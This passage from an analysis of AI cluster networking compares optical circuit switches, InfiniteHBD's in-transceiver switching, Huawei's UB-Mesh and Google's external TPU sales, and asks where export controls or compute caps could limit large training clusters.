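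The R300 typically loses less than about 29% of the light (1.5 decibels) in the wavelength band around 1,300 nanometres, which Google's links also use. Marvell's *optical circuit switching for scaling ai* describes a 2026 demonstration in which the R300 worked with several kinds of transceiver built on Marvell's chips, including 1.6-terabit-per-second modules. The demonstration suggests that buyers can combine parts from different suppliers, though Marvell and the R300's maker were promoting their own products.

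Lumentum competes with Coherent, another US company, whose switches steer light with liquid crystals, and with the Swiss company Huber+Suhner, whose switches aim the fibres themselves. Marvell cites a forecast that annual revenue from optical circuit switches will exceed $3.5 billion by 2029, more than twice the 2025 figure. A regulator would find it hard to keep these switches from a determined buyer because the market is growing and has several suppliers.

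The performance tests in the US export rules for AI chips don't fit an optical circuit switch, because its mirrors do no calculations. Other entries in the rules cover telecommunications equipment, and an exporter has to establish how each model is classified. For some buyers, the classification matters less than who they are. Since 2019, for example, US companies have needed a licence to sell Huawei almost anything the export rules cover.

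### Circuit switching inside the transceiver

Shou and colleagues propose removing the separate optical switch as well. Their design, InfiniteHBD, puts a small circuit switch in every transceiver, so the transceiver itself can direct light to different destinations. The researchers come from Peking University, the Chinese AI developer StepFun and the photonics company Lightelligence.

Each transceiver can send light to a neighbouring server, to a backup server further along, or back into its own server. The switch divides the light between two channels on a chip and heats one of them slightly. This changes how the two beams combine, and so which exit the light takes. Switching takes less than a millisecond.

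If servers 1, 2 and 3 form a line and server 2 fails, servers 1 and 3 change to their backup paths and connect directly. The server at each end of a group connects back to itself, which turns the line of servers into a ring of GPUs. An operator can make such a ring almost any length, and a failure usually removes only one server.

The researchers had not yet tested this switching when they described it. They had built a test board with the control chip and an early version of the optical chip without the switching part. A complete chip was in packaging and testing. Their 32-GPU ring used ordinary transceivers, and they rearranged it by hand. An all-reduce used 77.1% of the ring's bandwidth with 16 GPUs and 77.3% with 32, compared with 81.8% in an eight-GPU H100 server. Those measurements support using rings for an all-reduce, but only at a very small scale.

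The results for large clusters come from simulations. Shou and colleagues used 160 days of failure records from a cluster of about 3,000 GPUs to estimate that failures would leave 0.44% of healthy GPUs unusable when jobs split each calculation over 32 GPUs, compared with 9.67% for Nvidia's NVL72 and 10.30% for TPU v4. They estimated the network's cost at 31% of NVL72's.

The claimed 3.37-fold gain over eight-GPU servers needs more caution. It applies to Llama 3.1 405B on 131,072 GPUs, where the new design reached 18.5% of peak speed and the eight-GPU servers reached 5.5%. With 16,384 GPUs, the simulation gave 37.6% for the new design and 25.8% for the eight-GPU servers. But Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained this model on eight-GPU servers, so the simulation probably understates the performance of these servers.

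InfinitePOD also keeps a packet-switched network. Its rings carry only tensor-parallel traffic, while gradients and other traffic between groups go through ordinary switches. A compute cap in those switches would slow training unless the operator rewrote the software to send gradients around the rings.

Export controls would do little to stop China from developing these transceivers. The optical chip uses a 65-nanometre process, which is about 20 years old and far less advanced than the chipmaking that US rules target.

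### Huawei's directly connected design

Huawei already makes AI chips that can forward data for one another. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which each rack holds 64 of these chips on eight boards. Every chip links directly to the seven others on its board and to the seven chips in the same position on the other boards, so any two chips in a rack are at most two hops apart.

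Sixteen racks in a 4×4 grid form a group of 1,024 chips. Each rack has cables to the three others in its row and the three others in its column. Larger switches join these groups into a system of about 8,000 chips, and a conventional network can extend it to 100,000 or more.

UB-Mesh is not fully switchless even within one of these groups, because each rack contains 72 small packet switches that connect the AI chips to ordinary processors and to other racks. The cables between racks plug into these switches at both ends, so a cap in the switches could divide the group's 1,024 chips into sets of 64. But Huawei, like Google, makes its own switches, so no independent supplier could install the cap.

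Liao and colleagues report that Huawei has manufactured the chips, switches and other modules, but they do not report a deployed cluster. Their performance figures come from a simulator that they adjusted to match test hardware. In a simulated system of about 8,000 chips, direct links within the racks gave 93% to 96% of the training speed of a fully switched rack. Compared with a fully switched network, the whole design used 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules. Huawei estimated from its own cost data that the network would fall from 67% to 20% of the system's cost.

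The small loss of speed depends on the models. In a mixture-of-experts model that Huawei analysed, all-to-all exchanges between experts made up 1.5% of the traffic, and about 97% came from splitting calculations and long texts among nearby chips. The mixture-of-experts models in the simulations had 16 or 32 experts, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 256 in each expert layer. Liao and colleagues say that UB-Mesh can also support models with very many experts, but they did not include one in their speed comparisons.

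Huawei has more trouble obtaining AI chips than network parts. In 2020, US rules cut the company off from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A network that needs few switches and optical modules saves money, but it cannot make up for a shortage of AI chips.

### TPUs outside Google

Until recently, anyone who wanted to use TPUs had to rent them from Google, which kept control of the cables and optical switches. Pichai (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Google would begin delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers". Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* quotes Google's finance chief as saying deliveries started in the second quarter of 2026. Google expects most of the revenue in 2027.

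The known buyers are large companies. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* names Anthropic as a customer that installs TPU systems in its own data centres. Meta uses TPUs to run finished models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, and that Anthropic's share-offering filing ties roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to them.

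Other companies will rent out TPUs. Oracle's cloud will offer them from 2027, according to *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (Hale, 2026). Google is also setting up a US cloud company with the investment firm Blackstone. Customers of these clouds would get computing time, but not necessarily any control over the cabling.

IEEE ComSoc cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts, worth $84 billion, in 2027. Google has said that an Ironwood pod draws nearly 10 megawatts, so that would be about 30 pods' worth of chips in 2026 and 320 in 2027, at roughly $260 million per pod.

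These sales may not give a buyer a pod-sized torus. Pichai said Google would deliver the chips "in a hardware configuration", which leaves open whether the optical circuit switches are included. Without them, a customer could run each cube as a separate 64-chip torus or join cubes with fixed fibres. A customer with its own optical switches would also need software to control them.

Google can also sell the same chip with a different network. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* describes a new system, TPU 8tx, that connects TPU 8t chips in the Boardfly layout instead of a torus. Google intends it for running finished models confidentially and for small-scale training. A government worried about large training runs could therefore ask Google to supply some customers with only the smaller kind of system.

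Demand exceeds supply, so Google also decides who has to wait. CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* quotes Pichai as saying that Google's first priority is keeping enough TPUs for its own most advanced AI work. The Information reports that Google's talks with the cloud companies CoreWeave and Crusoe about hosting TPUs produced little. Google instead arranged for a smaller company, Fluidstack, to help deliver TPUs to Anthropic, and guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt to support the arrangement.

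### Software for placing the work

Programming TPUs is becoming easier. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that Google's software now supports PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, and popular programs for running trained models. ServerNews' *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU* (2026) reports that Google has open-sourced its PyTorch software for TPUs. Developers can therefore move models from GPUs to TPUs with less rewriting.

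That software runs the model but does not configure the fabric. In Google's pods, Borg, Pod Manager and the TPU software library do that, and the owner of a large torus also needs an equivalent of them. The control software in Lumentum's switches can set up a circuit on command, but another program has to determine which circuits a job needs.

How hard this software is to write depends on how often the layout changes. Fixed rings require the least work because Nvidia's standard communication library already performs ring all-reduces. Huawei's more elaborate method for UB-Mesh lists the possible ways to divide a model among the chips, estimates the communication time for each, and searches for the fastest. A well-funded AI developer could write such a program for one training run. Matching Google's ability to run thousands of different jobs on the same machines would take much longer.

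### The tightest constraint for each operator

Google has no serious shortage of optics or software, so its only limit is how many chips it can have made. A company that wants its own TPU pod depends on Google for the chips and probably the control software, but could buy optical switches elsewhere. Huawei has a suitable chip design and network, and is limited mainly by chip production.

A company that already owns thousands of Nvidia GPUs has the chips it needs to connect servers in rings. It would also need cables, modest software changes, and either optical switches or a tolerance for long interruptions. It could train a large dense model this way, but would have more trouble with a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are spread across many servers.

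Chips are therefore the tightest constraint on building a large torus, and restricting sales of optical circuit switches would add little. A regulator trying to limit such machines outside Google would do better to start with Google's TPU sales, because the buyers are few and Google knows where it delivers the racks. Google could, for example, deliver each cube as a closed torus, and inspectors could later check that the owner had not joined the cubes.
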